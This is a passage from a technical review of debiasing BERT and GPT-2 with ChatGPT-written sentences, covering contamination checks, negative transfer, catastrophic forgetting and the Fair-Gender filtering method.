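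Finally, ChatGPT's sentences closely resemble the test items. Both StereoSet items and ChatGPT sentences such as "The woman was remarkably stoic" are short and link a group to a trait. Training an adapter on hundreds of these sentences therefore gives it material very similar to the test. Wikipedia provides much less of this material, since few of its sentences have this form.

### Whether ChatGPT had seen the tests

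Both benchmarks were public before ChatGPT existed, so its training text may have included them. If ChatGPT had reproduced test sentences, the adapters would have been trained on test data. Han and colleagues acknowledge this risk and checked for it by counting how many of the StereoSet test set's group words, associated words and pairs of the two also appeared in the generated text. For comparison, they did the same with CrowS-Pairs, which was written independently of ChatGPT.

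| Text compared with the StereoSet test | Shared group words | Shared associated words | Shared pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender: targeted text | 68.9% | 10.5% | 0.8% |
| Gender: general text | 8.9% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Gender: CrowS-Pairs | 76.7% | 23.3% | 4.5% |
| Race: targeted text | 19.5% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Race: general text | 2.4% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Race: CrowS-Pairs | 2.7% | 21.4% | 0.7% |

The column for pairs is the most informative, because a copied test item would contain both its group word and its associated word, and the two almost never appeared together in the targeted text. The targeted text shared many group words with the test, but so would any long list of words for men and women. Average sentence vectors gave a similar result, with the targeted gender text and CrowS-Pairs equally similar to the StereoSet test (a cosine similarity of 96.1 per cent for each).

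This is good evidence against wholesale copying from StereoSet. It does not cover copying from CrowS-Pairs, which served only as a point of comparison. The check also leaves out Wikipedia, so it can't show how much closer the generated sentences were to the test than Wikipedia's were.

The general text shared only 2.4 per cent of the racial group words with StereoSet, but it lowered GPT-2's racial SS on that test by about five and a half points, nearly half as much as targeted text did. So shared group words can't be the main reason for that improvement. On CrowS-Pairs, though, general text lowered the racial SS by less than one point.

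Han and colleagues also used BiasTestGPT, a newer test by several of the same researchers. Its group words and associated words come from psychological studies, and ChatGPT writes the sentences around them. This makes copying from an old benchmark unlikely, but ChatGPT also wrote the training text. The table gives GPT-2's SS before and after debiasing, with the gender text as the targeted text.

| Association tested | Before | General text | Targeted gender text |
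|---|---|---|---|
| Professions and gender | 73.75 | 66.14 | 64.46 |
| Professions and mathematics or arts | 57.14 | 63.89 | 64.18 |
| Mexican women and European men | 60.42 | 53.06 | 52.64 |
| Young and old people | 55.94 | 52.92 | 52.50 |

Three of the four biases shrank. The fourth, between professions and mathematics or arts, roughly doubled, from 7 to 14 points above the ideal. Han and colleagues describe the debiasing as effective across a variety of categories and do not discuss this exception. The results on BERT were mixed.

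The improvement on age is the most unexpected of these results, because the targeted sentences were about gender. Han and colleagues take such results as a sign that synthetic data generalizes, but the adapter may simply learn to give higher probability to slightly surprising words at the end of a sentence, whoever the sentence is about. That would lower SS on almost any test of stereotypes without changing what the model associates with a particular group. It would also explain why the three gender sets, with such different group words, gave nearly the same CrowS-Pairs scores for GPT-2 (a standard deviation of 0.44). Training on surprising sentences that mention no people would test this explanation. If SS still fell, much of the apparent debiasing would have little to do with social groups.

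### A missing control, and work since 2024

Further training can change a model's bias score even when the text was not designed to reduce bias. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* that debiasing studies often compare the debiased model only with the original. They argue for also comparing it with a model trained on the same kind of text without any debiasing.

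They tried this on Qwen3-0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, which is considerably larger than any model Han and colleagues used. They made their debiased corpus from human-written text about men and women by removing stereotyped sentences and adding swapped copies. Training on it seemed to help on several tests when compared with the original models, but many of the gains shrank or disappeared when compared with the control. On RedditBias, a test based on Reddit comments where a score nearer zero is better, Llama 3.1 8B scored −1.16 after training on unchanged text and −1.41 after training on text with ordinary swaps. For Llama 3.2 1B, unchanged text gave better results than both versions of the debiased corpus on two tests. Further training also reduced some of the Llama models' general ability. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, the smaller model lost 3.5 points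 and the larger one lost 6.4.

Han and colleagues have no control of this kind. Further training alone probably can't explain their result on race, since much more of it on Wikipedia hardly improved GPT-2's racial SS. The smaller gains are more doubtful, particularly for the three models without a Wikipedia comparison. A suitable control would be 500 ChatGPT sentences about the same groups, with the same length and word order, but with ordinary traits in place of the anti-stereotyped ones.

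As of December 2026, no one seems to have replicated the comparison or run a larger version with current models. The nearest follow-up, *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026), cites the study but has a language model add context to swapped sentences instead of writing new ones from scratch. A fair test of the effect of authorship would take fairly little work. It would involve taking 500 Wikipedia sentences that contain both a group word and an associated word, editing them to counter the stereotype, shortening them to the length of ChatGPT's sentences, and training on them in the same way.

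## How mismatched text harms the model that learns from it

Debiasing with ChatGPT's sentences worked much worse on BERT than on GPT-2. The sentences reduced BERT's language ability more than Wikipedia text did. Han and colleagues suspect distribution mismatch, meaning that the sentences may have been too unlike the text BERT had learned from. To judge that explanation, we need a measure of the harm and an account of how mismatch could cause it.

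### What counts as negative transfer

People usually describe negative transfer as extra data "hurting" a model, without saying what they are comparing it with. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, propose training the same algorithm with and without the extra data and subtracting the errors:

gap = R(A(E, T)) − R(A(∅, T))

A is the training algorithm, E is the extra data, T is the data from the task of interest, R is the expected error on that task, and ∅ means no extra data. Negative transfer has occurred if the gap is positive, meaning that the error is higher with the extra data than without it. Both runs must use the same algorithm, because otherwise a weak algorithm could make the data look harmful. It also has to be a particular algorithm, since the best conceivable one would ignore any harmful data.

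Wang and colleagues ran their own tests on images. In one, a network had to recognize office objects in photographs from a high-quality camera, with help from Amazon product pictures. When 10 per cent of the camera photographs had labels, clean Amazon pictures lowered the error by 28.4 percentage points. The researchers then added visual noise and random labels to more and more of the Amazon pictures, and at a rate of 90 per cent, the pictures raised the error by 18.4 points. When half of the camera photographs had labels, even the clean Amazon pictures raised the error, by 4.6 points.

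A learner that already does well has little to gain from extra data and more to lose. BERT and GPT-2 are roughly in that position because they have learned from billions of words before debiasing begins. For them, the run without extra data is just the original model, so the drop in LMS roughly measures the gap in language ability. The change in SS gives a second gap, for bias. The two gaps can have opposite signs, since a corpus can make a model less stereotyped but worse at language.

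### A bound on the error, and how far it applies

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do when it learns from one kind of data and then has to work on another. For a classifier h, and leaving out a term for sampling error:

error on the task ≤ error on the extra data + ½ d + λ

The first term on the right is how often h is wrong on the kind of data it learned from. The second, d, measures how different the inputs are. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers of the type in use, between how often the pair disagrees on one kind of data and how often it disagrees on the other. Computing d exactly is usually impractical, but a developer can approximate it by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of text apart. If that classifier does no better than chance, the texts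 are similar as far as such classifiers can detect.

The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier can reach on both kinds of data. It is large when the same input has different correct answers in each. Suppose a debiasing corpus always has "she" after "The engineer said that", while ordinary text has "he" four times out of five. The best single classifier predicts "she", with an error of 0 on the corpus and 0.8 on ordinary text, so λ is 0.8. If the corpus always had "he", λ would be 0.2.

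Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews, training classifiers to tell positive clothing reviews from negative ones with the help of reviews of other products. The more the other reviews differed from clothing reviews, the higher the error. They also calculated that, with values close to those in their tests, a developer with more than about 3,130 labelled examples from the task itself gets the lowest value of the theory's bound on error by ignoring the other reviews, however many there are.

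The theorem is a poor fit for further training of a language model. It covers classifiers with two possible answers, while a language model spreads probability over tens of thousands of tokens. It also doesn't account for the model's earlier training. For small corpora, the sampling term is too large for the bound to be informative. With 500 sentences of each kind and a classifier as simple as the one for reviews, the term is about 27, though an error rate cannot exceed 1. Even in the review tests, Ben-David and colleagues used only the shape of the bound, not its numerical value.

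The distinction between different inputs (d) and different answers (λ) carries over. Wang and colleagues found some evidence that different answers do more damage. Using two very similar sets of photographs, they disturbed every extra image but left the labels correct, and the extra images still lowered the error by 6 to 8 points. When they disturbed both images and labels at a rate of 90 per cent, one of the same methods had an error 8.2 points higher than without the extra images. This is a concern for debiasing, which changes the answers on purpose. Random labels are much cruder than a corrected pronoun, but the result is a reason not to assume that the intended change is harmless.

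### The mismatch that debiasing needs

For language models, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a more natural measure of mismatch. It is the average extra loss, in log probability, from predicting text from one distribution with a model of another. If q is the distribution of sentences in the debiasing corpus and p is the target model's distribution, the model's average loss on the corpus is the entropy of q plus D(q ‖ p). Training can reduce only D(q ‖ p).

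Now split each sentence into the word that matters for bias, w, and its context, c. The chain rule of probability splits the divergence in the same way:

D(q ‖ p) = D(q(c) ‖ p(c)) + average over c of D(q(w | c) ‖ p(w | c))

The first term covers the topic, style and vocabulary of the contexts. The second covers how the group word or associated word in each context compares with what the model predicts there. Debiasing doesn't need the first term, but it does need the second, because a corpus that completed every sentence as the model does would correct nothing.

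An illustration with invented numbers shows how unequal the two can be. Suppose a model gives "she" a probability of 0.2 and "he" 0.8 after "The engineer said that", and the corpus has each pronoun half the time. The wanted mismatch is

0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.2) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.8) = 0.22 nats

where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms. Suppose also that the corpus has an unfamiliar style, with contexts of ten words, and that each word is on average half as probable under the model as it is in the corpus. That adds 10 × ln 2, or 6.9 nats, about 31 times as much. Most of what the model could learn from such a corpus would have nothing to do with engineers or gender.

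The intended part of the mismatch can be larger. If the model initially gave "she" a probability of 0.05, raising it to 0.5 would contribute 0.83 nats. A corpus that always used "she" would contribute 1.61 nats even from the original 0.2, and a model that fitted it perfectly would never predict "he" for an engineer.

The split is also less clean when w is an associated word. BERT might give "stoic" a low probability in "The woman was remarkably stoic" partly because of a stereotype, but "stoic" is also rare in sentences about men. Only the difference between the groups needs correcting, so the rest of the surprise is unwanted even though it falls in the second term. The formula is only a guide for BERT anyway, because a masked model predicts words from the context on both sides and does not directly assign a probability to a whole sentence.

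### Forgetting in gender debiasing

Training on a word changes the model more when the model gives that word a low probability. In the final layer, the update to the correct word's score is proportional to one minus the word's current probability, which is 0.1 for a word the model already gives 0.9 and 0.99 for a word it gives 0.01. The parameters that change also help predict many other words in other sentences, so a large update for one word can worsen good predictions elsewhere. Over thousands of steps, this can become catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities through training on new data.

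In *Improving Gender Fairness of Pre-Trained Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, Fatemi, Xing and colleagues (2021) measured the loss in performance in the base version of RoBERTa. They collected Wikipedia sentences that mention professions with a gender stereotype, added gender-swapped copies, and trained all the model's parameters on both sets. They then tested it on eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The average score fell from 86.5 to 80.2, and the score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 64.1 to 38.9.

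RoBERTa's original training text included Wikipedia, so this kind of writing was not new to the model. But the new corpus had only 6.1 gigabytes of text, compared with the original 160, and all of it was about professions. Fatemi and colleagues therefore trained another copy on the same sentences without the swaps. It averaged 81.4, a loss of 5.1 points from the narrow selection of text alone. The swaps added only 1.2 points to bring the total loss to 6.3. In terms of the chain rule, most of the damage seems to have come from the contexts and little from the corrected pronouns. The two losses may not always be additive, but the comparison agrees with Meade and colleagues' finding that ordinary Wikipedia text lowered LMS about as much as swapped text did.

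Their remedy, GEEP, freezes the whole model, gives each of 303 professions a new, randomly initialised vector, and trains only those vectors on the swapped corpus. This brought the GLUE average to 83.3, so GEEP avoided about half the loss. It also reduced bias more than full training did. Winogender tests whether a model can work out which person a pronoun refers to when one of them has a stereotyped job. Accuracy on it was 50.9 per cent for RoBERTa, 57.3 after full training and 64.5 with GEEP. The remaining loss on GLUE makes sense, because the new vectors replace everything the old ones contained about each profession, not only its gender.

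BERT forgot less than RoBERTa, falling from 82.0 to 81.3 on GLUE after full training. Fatemi and colleagues point out that the debiasing corpus was closer to BERT's original training text in size and source. This fits the mismatch explanation, but they also trained BERT for only 10,000 steps instead of 100,000.

Training can harm a model even when its original weights are frozen. Han and colleagues froze BERT and trained only an adapter, yet BERT still got worse. An adapter changes how the model processes every sentence, whereas GEEP's new vectors affect only sentences that mention one of the listed professions.

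### Evidence from larger models

Later studies of forgetting used models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. These experiments test the mechanism more directly, although they were not about debiasing.

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, proved an upper limit on how much worse a single training step can make a model on its old tasks:

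forgetting ≤ C₁ η √L + C₂ η² L

Here η is the learning rate, L is the loss on the current batch of training text, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the network. For small learning rates the first term dominates, so quadrupling the loss doubles the limit. The proof assumes a simple training algorithm and smooth networks, and actual forgetting may be far below the limit. Still, the result gives a reason to expect harm from text to which the model assigns low probability.

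Training a model on words to which it assigns low probability does seem to harm its performance on other tasks. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to solve short programming problems. When the model was trained on human-written solutions, which had an average perplexity of 4.83 for the model, its performance on other tasks fell by 34.7 per cent. When it was trained on correct solutions it had written itself, with a perplexity of 1.16, that performance rose by 3.1 per cent.

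This is an important counterexample for debiasing because the generated text was the safer choice here. The outcome depended on how familiar the text was to the model that learned from it. Text generated by Llama is about as familiar to Llama as text can be, while text generated by ChatGPT may be quite unfamiliar to BERT.

Wu and colleagues also trained on the human solutions but excluded from the loss all tokens to which the model gave a probability below 0.4, roughly a quarter of the total. This removed nearly all the forgetting in Llama and in the smaller Gemma 2 2B. But for Gemma, excluding a random quarter of the tokens also reduced the drop on other tasks, from 38.2 per cent to 8.6 per cent, while excluding the improbable ones eliminated it. For Llama, a learning rate 200 times lower reduced the drop to 1.6 per cent even with every token included. Improbable tokens are therefore one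 cause among several, and their effect depends heavily on the training settings.

Skipping improbable words would be a poor remedy for a debiasing corpus, because those words are often the corrections. Prashant and colleagues ran into the same problem when they taught Qwen3-4B facts about invented authors. Its accuracy rose from 53.5 to 83.5 per cent with ordinary training but only to 53.8 per cent with Wu and colleagues' method. Prashant and colleagues' alternative, FINCH, keeps every word and lowers the learning rate when the loss is high. Accuracy with FINCH reached 83.3 per cent, and the average score on four general tests rose by 0.1 points instead of falling by 9.6. They did not try it on debiasing. It would slow learning from both unfamiliar style and corrected stereotypes, but it would not discard the corrections.

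Correcting a strong stereotype may be especially damaging to a model's other abilities. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026), Diao, Yang and colleagues studied "confident conflicts", in which a model is nearly certain of one word and the training text has another. When they excluded these words from training, forgetting almost disappeared. They then gave each word less weight the more certain the model was at that point. Ordinary training on mathematics lowered Qwen3-4B's average on general tests by 4.6 points, while weighted training lowered it by 1.0. Such a conflict occurs when a model gives "she" a probability of 0.95 after a sentence about a nurse and the training text has "he". Their method would reduce the damage by giving the correction little weight, so the model would learn little from it.

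The harm may depend more on how far training shifts the model's predictions overall than on any single word in the corpus. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured the KL divergence between a model before and after training, using data from the new task. This divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network, and 71 per cent in experiments with Qwen 2.5 3B. The image task allowed many different sets of correct labels, and the network forgot less when trained on the set closest to its existing predictions than with any other method they tried. Many different corpora could likewise teach a model to treat "she" and "he" equally after "engineer", and this result suggests using the one that is otherwise closest to what the model would write. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52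 across its models, methods and datasets, and a larger divergence did not always go with more forgetting.

### What happened to BERT

The table gives Han and colleagues' results for BERT with adapter tuning. The last column is for loss-guided prompting, their attempt to reduce the mismatch.

| Bias and measure | Before | Wikipedia | Targeted text | Loss-guided text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, LMS | 84.17 | 84.34 | 81.48 | 82.27 |
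| Race, StereoSet SS | 57.03 | 59.10 | 54.96 | 55.02 |
| Race, CrowS-Pairs SS | 62.33 | 57.20 | 61.75 | 60.95 |
| Religion, LMS | 84.17 | 84.45 | 82.48 | 82.34 |
| Religion, StereoSet SS | 59.77 | 58.93 | 61.49 | 58.78 |
| Religion, CrowS-Pairs SS | 62.86 | 68.00 | 62.86 | 59.05 |
| Gender, LMS | 84.17 | 84.97 | 79.20 | 82.00 |
| Gender, StereoSet SS | 60.28 | 56.04 | 60.72 | 59.55 |
| Gender, CrowS-Pairs SS | 57.25 | 51.68 | 54.96 | 53.44 |

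For all three kinds of bias, Wikipedia text slightly raised LMS and targeted text lowered it. On race, targeted text did bring both stereotype scores closer to 50. On gender, it lowered BERT's LMS by five points and slightly worsened its StereoSet SS. Wikipedia text did better on all three gender measures. On BiasTestGPT, the newer test with sentences written by ChatGPT, the targeted gender text strengthened BERT's association between professions and gender from 66.76 to 68.60.

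Mismatch is a reasonable explanation for this, since Wikipedia was part of BERT's original training text and ChatGPT's sentences were less like that text. GPT-2 learned from other web pages, and on race the order was reversed, with Wikipedia lowering LMS more than targeted text did. On religion and gender, however, Wikipedia harmed GPT-2 no more than ChatGPT's sentences did.

### Guiding the generator with BERT's losses

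Han and colleagues tried to get ChatGPT to write sentences that were more likely under BERT. For each kind of bias, they computed BERT's loss on every sentence in the targeted corpus, then gave ChatGPT the 50 sentences with the highest loss and the 50 with the lowest, along with their scores. ChatGPT used these examples to write a new corpus, and the researchers trained a new adapter on it.

LMS rose from 81.48 to 82.27 on race, recovering less than a third of the drop, and from 79.20 to 82.00 on gender, recovering more than half. It did not recover at all on religion. The averages come from three runs each, and the gender runs varied widely (a standard deviation of 1.68 for the loss-guided text), so some of the recovery could be chance.

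The stereotype scores make the result more persuasive. Five of the six moved closer to 50 than they had been with the first targeted corpus, and the sixth, for race on StereoSet, hardly changed. A generator could easily lower BERT's loss by writing sentences that agree with BERT's stereotypes. LMS would then recover because there was less to correct, but SS would move back towards its original value. The new sentences seem to have less of the unwanted mismatch and to keep the wanted one.

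This is not proof, because the second corpus was also a second attempt, and its sentences may have been better, simpler or more varied for reasons unrelated to BERT's losses. In a control, ChatGPT would rewrite the corpus after seeing the same hundred sentences with the scores removed or shuffled. Comparing BERT's average loss on the two corpora would also help show whether the new sentences were more familiar to it.

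The training format is a rival explanation. Han and colleagues hid only the associated word, not random ones, so nearly every answer BERT had to learn was surprising, such as "stoic" or "innovation". Training on five hundred such examples could lower LMS, which is higher when a model prefers sensible answers, even if the sentences matched Wikipedia's style perfectly.

A language model can apply what it learns from one text to unrelated contexts. In an experiment in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), a model learned from one text that "vermilion" was the color of joy in an imaginary setting. It then also used "vermilion" to describe human skin, polluted water and sand. The effect was stronger when the word had been less probable before training, particularly when its probability was below about one in a thousand.

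Differences in learning rate are a less likely cause. BERT's was twice GPT-2's, but LLaMA-3B's was ten times GPT-2's.

Telling these explanations apart would take little computing. A researcher could put the same associated words in two sets of contexts, one familiar to BERT and one not, and train on each with the same masking. If LMS fell equally in both cases, unfamiliar style would not be the problem. Another test would be to mix ordinary Wikipedia passages into the generated corpus. Prashant and colleagues note that mixing in old training data is a common way to limit forgetting, but that developers rarely have the original text of modern models. Much of BERT's training text, however, is freely available.

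Loss is also an imprecise criterion for choosing sentences, since both unfamiliar wording and the surprise needed for debiasing raise it. Later methods select text by its estimated effect on the target model or by how uncertain the model is about it.

### Does generated text make a model less robust?

If generated text were harmful in itself, it should also do damage when the mismatch is small. Zhang and Pavlick (2025) came close to testing this in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, though not on social bias. They studied a shortcut in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models often answer "yes" when every word of the second sentence appears in the first. This works for many ordinary examples, but "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not follow from "The lawyer thanked the judge".

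Zhang and Pavlick expected generated examples to contain the shortcut more often than human-written ones and to make a model rely on it more. They used Llama-2-7B both as the generator and as the model to train. They trained the generator on MultiNLI, a large collection of human-written inference examples, and used it to write about 1.8 million new ones. The other models were first trained on one of six amounts of MultiNLI data, from zero to 391,722 examples. Zhang and Pavlick then trained each model further on 18,020, 36,040 or 73,080 examples, either human-written or generated, and tested it on MultiNLI and on HANS, a test built to catch models that rely on such shortcuts.

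The pattern Zhang and Pavlick expected, with better results on MultiNLI and worse ones on HANS, appeared clearly only for the model that had started with 20,000 examples. The model that had started with the full collection also got noticeably worse on HANS, but the decline wasn't steady as the amount of generated text grew. For models with little earlier training, enough generated examples improved MultiNLI accuracy about as much as human ones did. On HANS, human examples helped more or harmed less in most settings, but the difference was smaller than Zhang and Pavlick had predicted.

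The composition of the generated text helps explain this. Complete word overlap occurred in 3.9 per cent of the generated examples where the answer was "yes", compared with 1.6 per cent of the human ones. But it was also about twice as common in the other generated examples as in the corresponding human ones, so overlap was only a slightly better clue to the answer than in the human text.

As a check, Zhang and Pavlick selected generated examples in which overlap always meant "yes". Training on these examples pushed accuracy towards zero on the HANS items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The experiment could therefore detect harm from a strongly skewed corpus, and the unselected text did not cause harm on that scale. The result has limited bearing on debiasing BERT with ChatGPT, because the generator and the learner were the same model and most of the learners had already trained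 on the examples that the generator imitated.

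## Paired sentences filtered by their estimated effect on the target model

In January 2025 Yu and colleagues published Fair-Gender, a method for reducing gender bias in models such as BERT. Like loss-guided prompting, it is meant to prevent negative transfer from generated sentences. The researchers have the generator write many sentences, estimate each one's effect on the target model, and discard those that look unhelpful, rather than asking the generator for better ones.

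### Sentences in pairs

The team first prompts GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, to write ten sentences of about 20 words, each with a group word and an occupation. It then prompts the model for the same sentences with the group word and pronouns swapped. For example, a sentence about a father who works as a nurse and cycles to his hospital would be paired with the same sentence about a mother and her hospital.

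This is two-sided CDA in which a language model writes both the originals and the copies. Every sentence names a group and an occupation, so all of the text is relevant to the stereotype. The generator can also use context when it swaps words, so it should be less likely than a word list to produce errors such as "Spinster of Science". The pairs are also balanced, so "nurse" appears with "father" as often as with "mother". Han and colleagues, by contrast, asked ChatGPT only for the anti-stereotyped half of each pair.

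The team then scores the sentences for toxicity and keeps the least toxic 60 per cent. Because this share is fixed, the filter removes the other 40 per cent even if they are harmless. Most of them probably are, since Han and colleagues found almost nothing offensive in their ChatGPT sentences. If the team scores each sentence separately, the filter may also remove one sentence from a pair and keep the other, which would make the corpus less balanced.

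### A causal diagram of forgetting

The second filter is the unusual part of Fair-Gender. It relies on a causal diagram that researchers first drew for image recognition. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Distilling Causal Effect of Data in Class-Incremental Learning*, studied networks that learn new kinds of objects in stages and forget the earlier ones. Their diagram for ordinary training looks like this:

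old data → old features ← new images → new features → prediction

The "old features" are the numbers that the old network computes for a new image. They depend on both the image and the data the old network was trained on, so two arrows meet there. Causal theory calls such a meeting point a collider, and a collider blocks influence. According to the diagram, the old data therefore have no effect on the new predictions, and the network forgets them. This idealization ignores that the new network starts with the old one's parameters, on the grounds that their influence fades during training.

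A collider stops blocking the path between its causes once its value is known. Hu and colleagues explain this with a student whose grades depend on intelligence and effort. The two causes may be unrelated among students in general, but a student who has good grades and is not especially clever has probably worked hard. In the same way, fixing the old features links the old data to the new images, without requiring the old data to be stored. Hardly any two images have exactly the same old features, so in practice the method averages the network's predictions over an image and others with similar old features.

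On CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs, the method raised average accuracy from 50.76 to 58.53 per cent with five stored images for each old class. With ten stored images per class, using the ten nearest neighbours raised accuracy from 61.68 to 64.04 per cent, while using random neighbours lowered it to 53.80.

*Distilling Causal Effect from Miscellaneous Other-Class for Continual Named Entity Recognition* (2022) brought the idea to language, for models that learn to recognize new kinds of names in text. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Preserving Commonsense Knowledge from Pre-trained Language Models via Causal Inference*, then applied it to fine-tuning in general, and Fair-Gender takes its estimate from them. For a training example x₀ with nearest neighbours x₁ to x_K, the estimate is

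effect ≈ W₀ × P(y | x₀) + W₁ × P(y | x₁) + … + W_K × P(y | x_K)

Here y is the answer the model should give, and P(y | x) is the probability that it gives that answer for input x. The weights W add up to 1, and in principle an example gets more weight the more the original model's representation of it resembles its representation of x₀.

The step from the diagram to this formula is questionable. The effect of the old data should be the difference between two averages over all the examples, one for a model that has learned from the old data and one for a model that has not. Zheng and colleagues drop the second average because each of its weights is small. But those weights are probabilities over the examples, so they also add up to 1, and the second average may be about as large as the first. The remaining average is better understood as a smoothed prediction, which is high when the model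 gives the right answer both for an example and for others like it. It may be useful, but it does not measure how training on the example would change the model.

Zheng and colleagues used the formula as a training objective for multiple-choice questions, with questions that share a correct answer as neighbours. For example, "What has metal wings?" and a question about sending small cargo quickly both have the answer "airplane", so the model is trained to give that answer to both. With up to five neighbours per question, the accuracy of the large version of RoBERTa rose from 54.04 to 57.57 per cent on QASC, a set of science questions, and from 75.74 to 76.82 per cent on CommonsenseQA. Adding the same neighbours to the training set as ordinary examples gave no significant improvement, so the gain seems to come from predicting the answer jointly rather than from the extra data.

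As with the images, the result depended on how the researchers found the neighbours. When they compared the model's hidden states and ignored the answers, accuracy on QASC was 55.62 per cent. Random neighbours gave 55.77 per cent on QASC, but on CommonsenseQA they gave 74.61 per cent, which was lower than ordinary fine-tuning. This is a problem for debiasing, because a sentence about a father who works as a nurse has no answer to match.

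### From a training objective to a filter

Fair-Gender uses the estimate to divide the generated sentences into aligned ones, which the target model trains on, and unaligned ones, which are discarded. Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, discarded nothing and used ordinary fine-tuning for questions without close neighbours. They reasoned that many neighbours are a sign of knowledge the model already has and should keep, while an isolated question may contain something new that the model should learn. A filter that removes isolated sentences would therefore risk discarding new information.

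The Fair-Gender paper does not give the cut-off between aligned and unaligned sentences, so nobody can reproduce the split exactly, and the cut-off could matter a lot.

The estimate may also favour sentences that do little to reduce bias. A sentence's closest neighbour will often be its own swapped copy, since the two differ only in a few words. Suppose, for illustration, that the estimate averages over just these two, that y is the occupation, and that BERT gives "nurse" a probability of 0.6 in the sentence about the mother and 0.1 in the one about the father. Both sentences then score 0.35. If BERT gives "teacher" a probability of 0.5 in both versions of another pair, those sentences score 0.5. A cut-off of 0.4 would keep the teacher sentences, where there is no bias to correct, and drop the nurse sentences. The real filter may not work this way, depending on what the team treats as the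 prediction and whether swapped copies count as neighbours. But selecting sentences by BERT's loss has the same weakness.

### The two losses

After filtering, the team trains the target model on two losses. The first reduces bias by comparing how far each group is from a list of neutral words, such as occupations. The team does not define how it turns these distances into probabilities, but the loss has the same form as the one in ADEPT, for which Yang and colleagues do give a definition:

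p(n | g) = exp(−‖e_g − e_n‖² / 2ρ²) / Z

In this formula, e_g is the model's average vector for the words of group g, e_n is its vector for the neutral word n, and ρ is a constant that sets how quickly the numerator falls as the distance between the two vectors grows. Z is the sum of the numerators over all the neutral words, so each group's probabilities add up to 1. The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two groups' distributions, which is the average of their KL divergences from their mean distribution.

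If the only neutral words are "nurse" and "engineer", the probabilities might be 0.8 and 0.2 for women and 0.2 and 0.8 for men, which gives a divergence of 0.193 nats. If training moves them to 0.6 and 0.4 for women and 0.4 and 0.6 for men, the divergence falls to 0.020. It would be zero if both groups had 0.8 and 0.2, because the loss penalizes differences between the groups, not between the occupations.

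The second loss keeps the model's hidden states close to those of the original model, so that it retains its language ability as it becomes less biased. ADEPT has a similar term based on KL divergence.

Neither loss trains BERT to predict the words of the generated sentences, which only provide contexts in which BERT computes its vectors. This removes one possible cause of the damage to BERT in Han and colleagues' experiment, and the second loss directly penalizes most other kinds of damage. Both features would protect BERT even if the corpus were full of poorly matched sentences, so if BERT keeps its language ability, that alone does not show that the filter preserved it.

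### Results on BERT

Fair-Gender reduced BERT's average SEAT effect size for gender from 0.35 to 0.068. Auto-Debias had reduced it to 0.14. The table lists the other gender scores alongside those from Han and colleagues' comparison.

| BERT, gender | StereoSet SS | LMS | CrowS-Pairs SS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before debiasing | 60.28 | 84.17 | 57.25 |
| Adapter, Wikipedia | 56.04 | 84.97 | 51.68 |
| Adapter, ChatGPT's targeted sentences | 60.72 | 79.20 | 54.96 |
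| Fair-Gender | 55.34 | 85.30 | 50.43 |

These results are much better than those for ChatGPT's targeted sentences. LMS rose by about one point instead of falling by five, and both stereotype scores moved clearly towards 50. So generated text does not necessarily damage BERT's language ability, at least with a different loss and balanced pairs.

However, Fair-Gender beats Wikipedia by only 0.7 points on StereoSet, 0.3 on LMS and 1.25 on CrowS-Pairs. The gender part of CrowS-Pairs has 262 items, so the last difference is about three items. An adapter trained on a random fifth of Wikipedia got nearly the same result without a generator, toxicity filter or causal estimate.

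The comparison is harder to judge because the published ICAT for BERT after Fair-Gender doesn't match the paper's own SS and LMS. The paper reports 74.91, but its SS and LMS give 85.30 × 44.66 / 50, or about 76.2. An ICAT of 74.91 would require an SS of about 56.1 or an LMS of about 83.9, so at least one of the three figures seems to be wrong. The Wikipedia adapter's ICAT works out to 74.7, so Fair-Gender leads by about 1.5 points if its ICAT is 76.2, or by about 0.2 if it is 74.91.

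BERT did as well as before or better on language-understanding tasks. Its score on CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical, rose from 57.6 to 60.01. Its score on QNLI, where the model decides whether a passage contains the answer to a question, stayed at 91.3. The same group had already seen a larger gain with human-written sentences, so the gain on CoLA may not come from the quality of the generated ones.

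That earlier result comes from the team's 2024 paper, *Biases Mitigation and Expressiveness Preservation in Language Models*, in which Yu, Guo and colleagues debiased the large version of BERT with news commentary. They also reduced the difference between the groups' distances to neutral words, but measured it with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. A KL term again kept the model near its original state. They froze BERT and trained only a short prefix, a set of added numbers that the model processes along with its input. The CoLA score rose from 58.8 to 63.3, but by then the model had also trained on gender-swapped copies of the task's own sentences.

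This predecessor is the closest thing to a version of Fair-Gender with a human-written corpus. It reduced the distance of SS from 50 by 23 per cent on StereoSet (from 64.30 to 61.03) and by 68 per cent on CrowS-Pairs (from 60.34 to 53.32). Fair-Gender's reductions are 48 and 94 per cent. The two are about equal on SEAT, where the predecessor's three effect sizes have a mean absolute value of 0.065 after debiasing. Fair-Gender therefore does better on two of the three tests, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of the text, because the model size, the distance measure and the trained parameters may also have contributed.

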